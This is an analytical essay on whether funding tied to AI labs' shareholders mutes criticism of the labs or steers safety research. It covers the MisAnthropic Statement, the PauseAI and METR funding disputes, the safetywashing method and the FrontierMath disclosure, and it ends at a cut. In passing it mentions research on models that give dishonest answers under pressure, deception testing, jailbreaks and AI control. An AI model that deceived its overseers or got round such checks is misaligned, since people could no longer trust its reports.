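Luke Muehlhauser works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), he tried to correct misconceptions about what the organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, would fund. He wrote that frontier labs were creating enormous risks and taking inadequate precautions. He said several grantees regularly criticised the labs in official communications, but he thought this happened too rarely.

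Some readers doubted that it happened much, so he followed up with 32 links to examples that a colleague had collected. Twenty-nine lead to posts on X from 18 accounts, six of them from a single account. The other three lead to an essay, a scorecard of labs' safety practices that several grantees had helped to grade, and an open letter that several grantees had signed.

A commenter questioned some of the names on the list. Muehlhauser's colleague rechecked and found that Kelsey Piper and Sigal Samuel, journalists at Vox's Future Perfect, didn't belong there because Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect. Muehlhauser offered a similar post by a grantee, Matt Reardon. The commenter also asked about Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, which had avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of conflicts of interest. Muehlhauser replied that Open Philanthropy had funded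 the center before and would do so again. But if Neyman wrote his post while the center was avoiding the money, the post is evidence about researchers who refuse it.

Most of the list still stands after these corrections. Open Philanthropy's main donors owned part of Anthropic, and people who worked for Open Philanthropy or took its grants criticized frontier labs in public under their own names. So taking lab-linked money doesn't stop everyone from criticizing the labs.

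It is less clear what they risked. X encodes the time of posting in each post's identification number, and those numbers show that 22 of the 29 posts date from two short periods in 2024. Thirteen fall between 17 May and 6 June, just after the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left. Nine fall between 25 September and 1 October, a week that began with the resignation of OpenAI's chief technology officer. Many of the posts were therefore probably about OpenAI, in which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna own no stake, and which many other people were criticising at the time.

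At least one item, an essay by Stephen Casper, assessed Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders, a method for finding concepts inside a model. The criticism is useful, but a lab can accept doubts about a research method much more easily than a demand that it stop. Nearly all the items are personal posts, so they only weakly support Muehlhauser's claim about official communications.

### The break with Anthropic

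By late 2026 the criticism was much harsher. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition declared in *The MisAnthropic Statement* that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) while racing to build it first, using its safety reputation to court investors and staff, and lobbying for rules that suit it.

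The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, said in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it was joining the coalition. It later said in its newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, that it had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) set out the center's more specific charges, including that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if safeguards fell short and had lobbied to weaken safety bills. Mint identified the bills as proposals in California and New York.

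Nolan reported that some prominent safety researchers had openly broken with Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told her that the company was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its debut, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September. Anthropic replied that it was trying to make AI companies compete on safety and that it remained true to its vision.

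### Who pays the critics?

The statement's website lists 92 signatories. Many are mathematicians, lawyers, philosophers and novelists who have no obvious need for a lab shareholder's money, so their signatures are not evidence of its effects. A few run AI businesses and might gain if Anthropic's reputation suffered. Perhaps a fifth work for groups concerned with AI risks, whose funding varies widely.

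| Critic | Known funding | Evidence that recipients can criticize labs? |
|---|---|---|
| People on Muehlhauser's list | Salaries or grants from Open Philanthropy | Yes, though much of it may concern OpenAI |
| Mark Nitzberg, Center for Human-Compatible AI | About $17 million from Open Philanthropy, 2016–2021 | Yes, if the center still needs such money |
| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | More than $14 million from Open Philanthropy, 2016–2020; later support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Yes |
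| Holly Elmore, PauseAI US | Individuals, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Yes, though the fund's share is unclear |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | About $10 million from Open Philanthropy, 2022–2023 | Unclear without its present funders |
| Max Tegmark, Future of Life Institute | Mostly cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum | No |
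| Steven Adler, Guidelight AI Standards | No funder publicly identified | Unclear |

It is hard to tell from old grants whether a researcher risked losing funding by speaking out. Hendrycks took a real risk if the Center for AI Safety still hopes for money from Coefficient Giving, but he may have felt free to speak if the center had already given up on getting more.

Adler's case is also hard to judge. The Stanford Review, a campus newspaper hostile to effective altruism, found in its investigation *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that his co-founder advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. It also found that Adler had donated to a political committee financed largely by a group that Anthropic backs. These personal ties don't show who funds Guidelight.

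Casper is the only person on Muehlhauser's list who is also among the 92, though others may have signed without being named on the website. None of the 92 gives METR, Transluce or SecureBio as an affiliation. These absences are only weak evidence that funding makes researchers cautious, because an evaluator might reasonably refuse to sign a campaign against a company whose models it tests, whoever pays its staff.

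The Center for AI Safety claims in its newsletter that safety organisations have criticised Anthropic relatively little, partly because they fear losing future funding or jobs, and that Anthropic's leadership is "roughly" the field's sole funder. On the available evidence, the claim about funding is wrong, because Moskovitz and Tuna have been the biggest donors and Anthropic's founders have yet to transfer most of what they pledged. The claim about fear could still be right, since people can be afraid of losing money they haven't received yet, but the newsletter names nobody who kept quiet for that reason.

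### The PauseAI dispute

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which organises protests and lobbies for a global pause in frontier AI development. She has given different accounts of why Open Philanthropy did not fund the group. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she said the refusal was "for political reasons". In a later post, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she said Open Philanthropy had given her nonsensical reasons in 2023 and she now knew the real reason was that "they serve Anthropic's interests". She didn't explain how she knew. Transformer repeated the accusation in 2026.

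The suspicion has some basis. Moskovitz already owned Anthropic shares in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. These are conflicts of interest, but they can't show why somebody refused a grant.

Muehlhauser's published reasons are general and do not mention PauseAI. He wrote in 2024 that people cannot tell from a refusal why it was made, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. He said that most of the organisation's AI money had gone to training people and to basic research, and less to advocacy for particular measures. That would only partly explain why a protest group got nothing, because he also said that grantees regularly advocated policies which nearly all the frontier labs opposed.

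In later comments, lukeprog gave ordinary reasons why a good group might still be short of money. It may want more varied funders, its next project may fall just below the funding bar, or nobody at Coefficient may have had time to look at it. He also thought people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should make their case "loudly and repeatedly".

Elmore's earlier explanation has some indirect support. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures considered itself the wrong funder for some right-of-centre AI advocacy. PauseAI US isn't a right-of-centre group, but his statement shows that the donors had political limits unconnected to any lab shares. Others who replied to Elmore thought people simply disagreed about whether a pause movement would work, and one asked her for figures on what PauseAI had achieved and at what cost. Another pointed out that a refusal could mean anything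 from strong opposition to a near miss.

Elmore's charge is therefore unproven. But if Coefficient Giving never funds groups that call for a halt, the field will have fewer of them, whatever the funder's reason. The field would likewise have fewer critics if donors renewed critics' grants less often.

### Shareholders who fund calls for a halt

In the discussion under the same post, Elmore said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund was one of her funders. Much of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, so PauseAI US has taken lab-linked money too. Even so, in *Anthropic delenda est* (Latin for "Anthropic must be destroyed"), she called the company possibly the most insidious in the industry.

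This is better evidence of independence than anything on Muehlhauser's list, because the criticism is severe and targets a company in which the funder invested. It also shows that lab shareholders don't all fund the same views. How much Elmore had at stake depends on how much of her budget comes from Tallinn. She projected spending $440,000 for the year and said that her funding was more diverse than that of most charities in effective altruism. One donor had earlier given $90,000 through a crowdfunding site, according to Manifund's *PauseAI US*, which is about a fifth of that projected spending. A group with several donors of that size could probably survive losing one.

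MIRI, which began as a research institute and now argues for an international halt, has had money from both sets of shareholders. Open Philanthropy made its grants while MIRI mainly did mathematical research on alignment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported MIRI after it turned to campaigning, and in late 2025 offered to match about $1.6 million in donations. Open Philanthropy may have stopped because of MIRI's politics, but the dates are equally consistent with it having decided that the mathematical research wasn't producing useful results.

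Groups that call for a halt are still small compared with some of the groups that study models. Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant to Redwood Research would fund PauseAI US for about 80 years at its projected budget. This comparison isn't a fair measure of bias, since PauseAI US had a staff of three and was trying to raise only $1 million, but it does show how little a funder would have to spend to change the balance.

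One proposal would have PauseAI ask anyone giving more than £10,000 whether they have major financial interests in AI. The worry was that a donor with a stake in one lab might push the campaign towards attacking that lab's rivals.

### Why a list of critics can't settle the matter

Muehlhauser called his list a convenience sample, meaning that his colleague gathered whatever examples were easy to find. The list is enough to refute the claim that no grantee ever criticizes a lab, but it can't show whether grantees criticize labs less than they otherwise would, because it leaves out the people who said nothing.

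Suppose Open Philanthropy was supporting 500 people who might have commented on the labs, and 17 of them (3.4%) criticized one. The money apparently made no difference if 3% of similar researchers without it also criticized a lab, but it may have mattered a lot if 10% of them did. The list of 17 critics can't distinguish between these cases because it leaves out researchers without the money.

A list of public criticism also leaves out whatever researchers decided not to publish. A researcher who posts a joke about OpenAI's management but cuts a damaging paragraph about Anthropic from her next paper would appear on it as a critic.

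Counting every criticism equally is also a problem, because some go much further than others. The MisAnthropic signatories want the public to reject a company's whole strategy, while a critic of sparse autoencoders may only want better experiments. How much an author risks financially by criticising a lab also depends on who funds them. If the funder owns Anthropic shares, a call for tougher regulation of every lab could reduce the funder's wealth, while an attack on OpenAI alone might increase it.

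### A study that could do better

A useful study would start with everyone who had a chance to criticize a lab. It would need the names of people and groups who applied to the main funders over several years, including those who got nothing, and would collect what they all published. Readers who didn't know who had paid for the work would then score each criticism by how much it was likely to hurt the lab.

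Anthropic's employees may soon provide a good test, once they are free to give away most of their shares. The study could compare groups that begin to receive those gifts with groups that don't, and use criticism of other labs to allow for changes in a group's general mood. Here is how that might look, with invented numbers of criticisms:

| Groups | Anthropic, year before | Other labs, year before | Anthropic, year after | Other labs, year after |
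|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received gifts | 20 | 20 | 14 | 22 |
| Received none | 20 | 20 | 22 | 22 |

Among groups that received money from Anthropic employees, criticism of Anthropic has fallen by about 36% relative to their criticism of other labs, while the other groups show no change. Better conduct by Anthropic wouldn't explain the difference, because both sets of groups would have seen it. A sceptic could still argue that employees gave to groups that were already becoming more favourable to Anthropic.

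There may be too few research groups for a simple comparison to show whether lab-linked money reduces criticism. If 30% of groups would normally criticise Anthropic in a year, and gifts from its employees reduced that to 15%, the comparison would need about 120 groups with gifts and 120 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The study could estimate how many researchers withhold criticism by using a list experiment, a survey method for questions that people may not answer honestly. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four and a fifth, such as "I have left out a criticism of a lab because of funding". If the first half average 1.9 true statements and the second half 2.1, about 20% have left out a criticism because of funding, and no one has had to admit it directly. But with 200 people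 in each half, the margin of error would be roughly 20 percentage points, so the true figure could be close to zero.

Only the funders could answer the separate question of whether critics lose their funding. They would have to release their records of refusals and renewals, along with what their staff thought of each application at the time.

### Predictions for 2031

A March 2026 essay on a forum for effective altruists offered a cruder test that needs no private records. If gifts from Anthropic's staff were capturing the field, its author expected to see the following within five years:

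1. Money derived from Anthropic equity makes up a dominant share of funding for AI safety nonprofits, which the author put at more than 40%.
2. Organisations that have recommended binding limits on frontier AI see their funding grow more slowly than the field's average.
3. METR's budget grows more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial government or other non-industry money.

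The author would admit to being wrong if non-industry sources supplied more than half of the field's funding and safety organisations' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

Writing the predictions down in advance is good practice, but their thresholds overlap. Anthropic money could reach 42% while non-industry sources supply 55%, which would fulfil the first prediction and also meet half of the condition for giving up the theory. The result could also depend on whether Coefficient Giving counts as industry, since most of its money came from Facebook and a growing part of its main donors' wealth is in Anthropic.

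The first prediction also concerns only how concentrated the funding is, and a field could depend heavily on Anthropic's shareholders and still criticize the company. The second prediction comes closest to Elmore's complaint. Transformer expects PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable, another group critical of the labs, to receive little of the Anthropic money. If their funding lags, someone will still have to show that they weren't less effective or less able to grow.

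Early evidence goes against the theory's third prediction, since Protos reported in 2026 that METR had announced $71 million in new commitments over six months. The author had acknowledged that METR might thrive or struggle for unrelated reasons and that no single prediction would be decisive.

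## Does the money favour research that is useful to the labs?

Researchers with lab-linked money may be free to criticise the labs even if funders in their field mostly pay for other work. The suspicion is that lab-linked money goes disproportionately to research whose results a lab can use in its products or safety claims without slowing down. That description fits better training methods, many evaluations and much of interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). It mostly doesn't fit research on when a government should halt a training run, who should pay for the damage a model does, or how outsiders could control a lab.

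A proper test would compare how lab-linked grants and other grants are divided among the kinds of work. No such comparison appears to exist. The kinds of work also overlap. If research finds that a model can help someone build a weapon, the lab may use the finding to decide what to fix, or a regulator may use it as grounds to block the model.

### What the labs' own researchers publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They began with 9,439 papers, taken from a public database and from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, and removed roughly half by searching for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation". They then used an OpenAI language model to decide which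 of the rest were actually about safety or reliability, which left 1,178. They also used the model to sort those papers into eight categories by title and abstract. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, it counted as half an OpenAI paper.

The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and about testing models, usually before release. Universities had come to do most of the research on ethics and bias.

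Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for words connected with areas they considered high-risk, such as medicine and misinformation. Papers containing these words made up 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. The breakdown by area is more informative than this small overall gap. The table shows their count for each area as a share of each group's total output.

| Area | Companies, per 1,000 papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers |
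|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Relative to their output, company researchers wrote about accuracy twice as often as academics did, and about misinformation only a third as often. A more accurate model is a better product, while a study of how a model spreads falsehoods is mainly useful to people outside the labs. But company researchers wrote about disclosure and auditing as often as academics did, which we wouldn't expect if the money favoured research that is useful to the labs.

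The table is based on small numbers of papers (the companies' figure for misinformation comes from eight), and the keyword search was loose. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research, so many were presumably about using AI in hospitals and banks. Strauss and colleagues also name three OpenAI models as their classifier in different places, and their totals vary from table to table.

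Even a cleaner study of this kind would give only indirect evidence about grants, because it sorts papers by where their authors work, not by who funded them. A professor with an OpenAI grant counts as an academic, and Abdalla and Abdalla found that such ties were common. A lab might also pay outsiders to do the work its own staff neglect, or study its products' effects on users and not publish the results. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' emphasis partly to commerce and partly to an "ideology" of existential risk. A donor who shared those beliefs but had no financial stake in the labs might choose much the same topics.

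### What funders ask outsiders to study

Calls for proposals and lists of winners are better evidence, since they concern outside researchers. In December 2025 the AI Safety Fund, which four companies and several philanthropists fund, announced more than $5 million for 11 groups chosen from over 100 proposals. Judging by the titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, seven projects test what models can do or how people might misuse them, three build monitors or detectors, one studies how sanctions work within groups of AI agents, and none is about regulating the companies. In its call for cybersecurity research, the AI Safety Fund asked for ways of "evaluating and improving the safe deployment of AI", which presupposes that AI will be deployed.

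Evaluations can still produce results that a lab would rather not have. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* lists the Virology Capabilities Test, by SecureBio and its partners, among the work the fund supported. The researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered about 44% of questions on practical problems in virology, compared with 22% for expert virologists in their own specialities. A regulator could cite that result to argue for restricting such models, but a lab could also use it to improve its filters and keep selling the model.

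The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote the agenda for the Alignment Project, to which Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft contribute. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists 11 fields, from cryptography and computational complexity theory to interpretability and AI control (ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it tries). It leaves out law and liability because the project covers only alignment and control. Still, the list doesn't seem to just follow the labs' wishes, since UK AISI deliberately chose areas it thought safety researchers underrated, and much of the theory seems far from any product.

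The project's first 60 awards include work of both kinds. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives three examples, one of which is a Stanford project on making the results of training easier to predict. The same researchers will test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, which would be useful to any lab. Another award went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system that includes a component trained to have as little agency as possible. The labs would have to change their business to adopt that approach fully, because they are competing to sell agents. Stanford's management science and engineering department describes a third project, a mathematical model of how training could produce a system that poses catastrophic risk. If ordinary training turned out to be enough to produce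 such a system, that would be an argument for stopping.

The labs may have had some say in these awards, although UK AISI ran the selection. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, UK AISI told applicants that reviewers would consider how a project fitted "industry or regulatory needs", and that each funder could score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic was already a funder. OpenAI joined later and said its money did not influence the selection process.

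OpenAI's own programmes are also mixed. The priorities for the Safety Fellowship it advertised in April included evaluation, robustness, "scalable mitigations" and oversight of agents, along with ethics (OpenAI, 2026). But OpenAI also offered grants to study AI and mental health, which drew more than 1,000 applications, and its suggested topics included how people express distress and delusion. This is research on harm from products already in use, an area that Strauss and colleagues thought companies neglected. The findings could help OpenAI improve its models, and could also help someone sue the company.

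Coefficient Giving's technical call looks much like the labs' lists. Granted AI, a directory of grants, says the call covers 21 areas, including adversarial machine learning (attacking models to find their weaknesses), model transparency and the psychology of language models. But Coefficient Giving funds governance work separately, so a technical call is the wrong place to look for research on law. Luke Muehlhauser said that grantees regularly advocated policies the labs opposed.

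Going by the topics they name, none of these programmes sought research on who should be liable when a model causes harm, how inspectors could verify that a lab had stopped training, or what evidence should be enough to make it stop. Public money has funded somewhat different research. The British government's *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* (2024) invited proposals to track how people use and misuse AI and to identify risks in particular sectors.

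The gap fits the suspicion about lab-linked money, but a handful of programmes is too few to confirm it. Lawyers and political scientists may get money from the same donors by other routes. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, an appeal for donations to a fund outside the labs, made an earlier version of the complaint, arguing that labs largely neglected alignment theory. That claim is now out of date, because several labs have since helped to pay for a good deal of this work through the Alignment Project.

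### When a safety score measures capability

Some research with "safety" in its title may mainly track how capable models are. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and their colleagues proposed a way to check. They collected dozens of models' scores on standard tests of general ability, such as knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the scores on a common scale and combined them into one capability score per model, using the weights that captured most of the differences between models (the first principal component). They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capability.

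The measure they used, Spearman's correlation, works as follows. For each model, take the difference d between its two ranks and square it. With n models,

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of the d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here is an invented example with five models:

| Model | Rank on capability | Rank on safety test A | Rank on safety test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| X | 3 | 4 | 5 |
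| Y | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 2 for test A and 14 for test B, so the correlations are 0.9 and 0.3. A lab could expect to climb the ranking on test A just by training a more capable model, and could then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing".

They found high correlations with capability for several well-known tests, including TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgements. Hendrycks had helped to create ETHICS, so the group was willing to criticise its own work. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) was much less closely tied to capability. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models tended to score as less safe because they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

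A safety test that correlates highly with capability can still be worthwhile, since people are better off if capable models also give truthful answers. But the correlation suggests that labs will probably improve on the test anyway, so a philanthropist who pays for progress on it may add little. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, because random scores would also have a correlation close to zero. The method also doesn't identify research that is useful to labs. Better defences against jailbreaks would easily pass this correlation check, yet a lab could adopt them and keep developing models just as fast.

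Ren and different colleagues followed this up in 2025 with MASK, a test that separates honesty from accuracy. They asked a model what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, the kind of difference that the earlier paper recommended looking for. The earlier paper's correlations came from models available in 2024, and someone would have to recalculate them to know whether they still hold.

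Safety-washing in the older, reputational sense is harder to measure, because it depends on why a company supports safety work and how it uses that work. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reported that OpenAI announced its fellowship on social media hours after a *New Yorker* investigation came out. According to that investigation, the company had dissolved two safety teams and dropped safety from the list of most significant activities in its tax filings. The timing looks bad, but OpenAI may have planned the fellowship for months. Even if the fellows do excellent research that passes Ren's test, OpenAI could have wanted the announcement mainly for its reputation.

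### Work that doesn't slow the companies down

Some people defend the lab-useful agenda openly. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable models. The new version dropped what many readers had taken as a promise to pause if safeguards fell short. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, argued for getting companies to adopt a growing number of measures that lower risk without delaying them, as Transformer reported. His argument runs roughly like this:

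1. Governments currently have little appetite for slowing AI, and a company that paused alone would give less careful rivals an opportunity.
2. If a safety policy demands expensive measures that reduce risk only slightly, people in the company will turn against it.
3. Companies will adopt measures that are ambitious but achievable, and governments find it much easier to require what companies already do.
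4. Safety advocates should therefore look for the most risk reduction they can get for each unit of commercial pain.

His main example was Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks by people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. He thought the company would not have made this defence so strong without the old policy, because many teams with other priorities had to cooperate. He was less happy with the old policy's future security requirements, which he believed Anthropic could meet in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or nearly pausing. He accepted that the new policy's flexibility would also allow a company to do very little.

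Karnofsky was writing about a company's policy, not about grants. But a donor who agreed with him would have good reason to fund research that labs can adopt easily, and many of the donors work where he does.

Transformer reported that critics see the argument as motivated reasoning, in which people find good reasons for what they already want to believe. A commenter on an effective altruism forum predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic are a reason to check his premises carefully, but they don't prove that the premises are false.

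The third premise has some support. Several labs had already written their own safety frameworks when California passed a law requiring large developers to publish them. The first premise is weaker, because whether governments want a halt depends partly on evidence. If nobody funds research that could justify a halt, governments will have less reason to want one, and their lack of interest will seem to confirm that such research would be a poor use of money.

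A simpler defence, which doesn't depend on politics, is that research reduces risk only if somebody uses it. If one project would cut the risk from a lab's models by 5% and the lab is 80% likely to adopt it, the expected reduction is 4%. If another would cut the risk by half, but the lab or its regulator is only 5% likely to act on it, the expected reduction is 2.5%, so the modest project is the better choice. If the second project's chance rose to 10%, its expected reduction would be 5% and it would be the better choice. People who disagree about funding can often agree on everything except that probability. Even a halt to AI development wouldn't make alignment research redundant, because someone would still have to work out how to build a safe system before development resumed.

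This calculation leaves out how the lab responds. If a new method halves the risk each time a lab uses a model, and the lab then uses the model twice as much, the total risk is unchanged. Such an increase in use is plausible. Strauss and colleagues note that applied alignment research helped make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent, since a model that follows instructions is much easier to sell. So the defence is strongest for methods whose reduction in risk per use outweighs the increase in use, and a funder would need to estimate both.

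Business Today (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that outside researchers could explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". If labs and their shareholders took that seriously, they would give some money to research they had no plans to use.

### The FrontierMath episode

Research that is useful to a lab can cause problems when its terms are undisclosed, as Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, found. In November 2024 it published FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians. The paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when earlier models had solved less than 2%. Around then, Epoch updated the paper to thank OpenAI for its support.

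In January 2025 a former Epoch contractor wrote on a public forum that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, confirmed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see a large share of the problems and solutions. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing this until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch later said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to about 50 so that it could check OpenAI's results independently.

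When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, the model solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, and the public model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December. The gap therefore doesn't show that OpenAI misused its access. But readers in December couldn't allow for that access because they didn't know about it. Most of the mathematicians didn't know either, so they couldn't decide whether to write problems for a lab.

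FrontierMath measures capability and is not safety research, but safety donors fund much of Epoch's work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022, nearly all of the donated money for which it gives amounts. Epoch now commits to disclosing industry sponsorship and data-access agreements, and when choosing partners it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it could publish. It still works for OpenAI, and for 2026 it lists an audit of FrontierMath's data and a tool for checking answers to unsolved problems. Its list may omit engagements worth less than $30,000.

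Epoch also accepts that many of its projects may help advance AI, and says it chooses them because their main purpose is to improve public understanding. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that any gains would give it more to spend in scenarios where its work matters most.

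## Can an evaluator that refuses lab money still depend on lab wealth?

Epoch AI chose to tie part of its savings to the price of AI stocks. An evaluator that owns no AI stock and charges labs nothing can still come to depend on those prices, without choosing to, if its donors own the shares. METR is the natural example because its rules on lab money are stricter than Transluce's or SecureBio's, and because a public dispute began in September 2026 over whether those rules achieve anything.

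### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR gets almost all its funding from donations, along with a small contract to advise the European AI Office. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of frontier systems, and it receives free tokens from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. METR also commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing any that remain in the assessments they affect.

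METR's ban on gifts from lab employees is recent. Barnes almost certainly wrote in 2025 that METR was open to such gifts, within a limit of half its income. Someone replied to her that METR had won its Audacious Project grant "last year", and METR announced that grant in October 2024. Her limit was loose, since even Transluce took a smaller share than that in 2025. In March 2026 METR was still describing restrictions on particular people at the labs, so it presumably adopted the full ban later that year.

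On its donation page, METR states the ban but gives no reason for it. Perhaps employees' shares had become so valuable that a few gifts could have far exceeded its other income, or perhaps METR wanted a simpler rule before it began working more closely with the labs.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid, as they are in larger and older industries. If an evaluator discloses its fees, readers at least know who the customer is. An evaluator that refuses fees needs donors instead, and readers then have to find out where the donors' money comes from.

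### The September dispute

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He named METR as an example and committed Anthropic to the idea regardless of what other labs did. Gyges (2026) quotes the proposal in full in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check.

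Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, went further on 14 September in a post on X that had nearly 5 million views when Protos covered it. The argument in Bass (2026) runs as follows:

1. Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, and they now make up most of its portfolio.
2. That foundation is by far the largest funder of a network of organisations, some of which fund METR.
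3. METR therefore cannot afford to publish anything that would disrupt Anthropic's growth.
4. The same money pays for frightening journalism about AI, which creates demand for evaluators such as METR.
5. As Anthropic grows, there is more money for both, whatever the facts about AI.

He concluded that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation.

*稱找第三方評鑑風險 X用戶：Anthropic自導自演AI末日論*, a report in the Chinese-language American newspaper World Journal, called the claims unverified and included Barnes's account of METR. She says METR must be independent to keep its research from following companies' goals, and she pointed out that it takes no money from frontier labs. That rebuts the payroll charge if "payroll" means money from Anthropic, but it leaves open whether METR's donors have a stake in Anthropic, which is the harder part of Bass's allegation.

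### Checking the links

The first step is partly right. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit, but they have not confirmed which one. Bass valued the shares at more than $7.7 billion. That was 0.8% of Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, and Protos reports that Forbes gave 0.8% as the upper limit of the donated stake. If Good Ventures held that much on top of the $10.1 billion in its latest available tax filing, the shares would have been about 43% of its assets in September, short of the majority Bass claimed. At the November listing price, the same stake would have been worth about $12 billion, or 54% of assets, so his claim could have become true after he made it.

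The second step is the weakest, because nothing public shows that METR now relies on Good Ventures. METR's list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete and has no amounts, so this doesn't prove that neither gives. METR's *Updates* announced $71 million in new commitments in August 2026 without saying who made them. One older payment did come from this source. In 2022 Open Philanthropy appears to have recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team before becoming a separate nonprofit at the end of 2023. That is small beside the roughly $17 million that METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced for its work.

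METR has other donors with lab wealth, and Bass could have made a better case from them. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn donates. It thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that Anthropic listed among the investors in its September 2025 funding round. It also thanks Schmidt Sciences, which is giving away Eric Schmidt's Google fortune. Google owns DeepMind and part of Anthropic.

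METR also takes money from pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's. An Anthropic employee who gave to such a fund without naming METR would not be directing the gift to METR, so on a natural reading the employee ban wouldn't cover it.

The list also includes the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, whose fortunes came from electronics and oil, and the UK AI Security Institute. So some of METR's donors have a stake in the labs and some have little or none, but outsiders can't work out the proportions. METR may be withholding some of this information deliberately. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), it sorts information, including about its funding and its relationships with labs, into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation.

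Bass's claim that the people at these organisations belong to one community and move between them is better supported. METR's technical staff includes Ajeya Cotra, who used to work on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, and Ryan Greenblatt, who came from Redwood Research. According to the profile *Holden Karnofsky* on METR's website, Karnofsky was once an unpaid adviser to METR and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. METR disclosed in one of its reports, which Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

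These ties would exist even if METR's entire budget came from Pew, so a rule about donations can't remove them. They may well matter more than an indirect interest in someone else's shares.

### Redwood's grant

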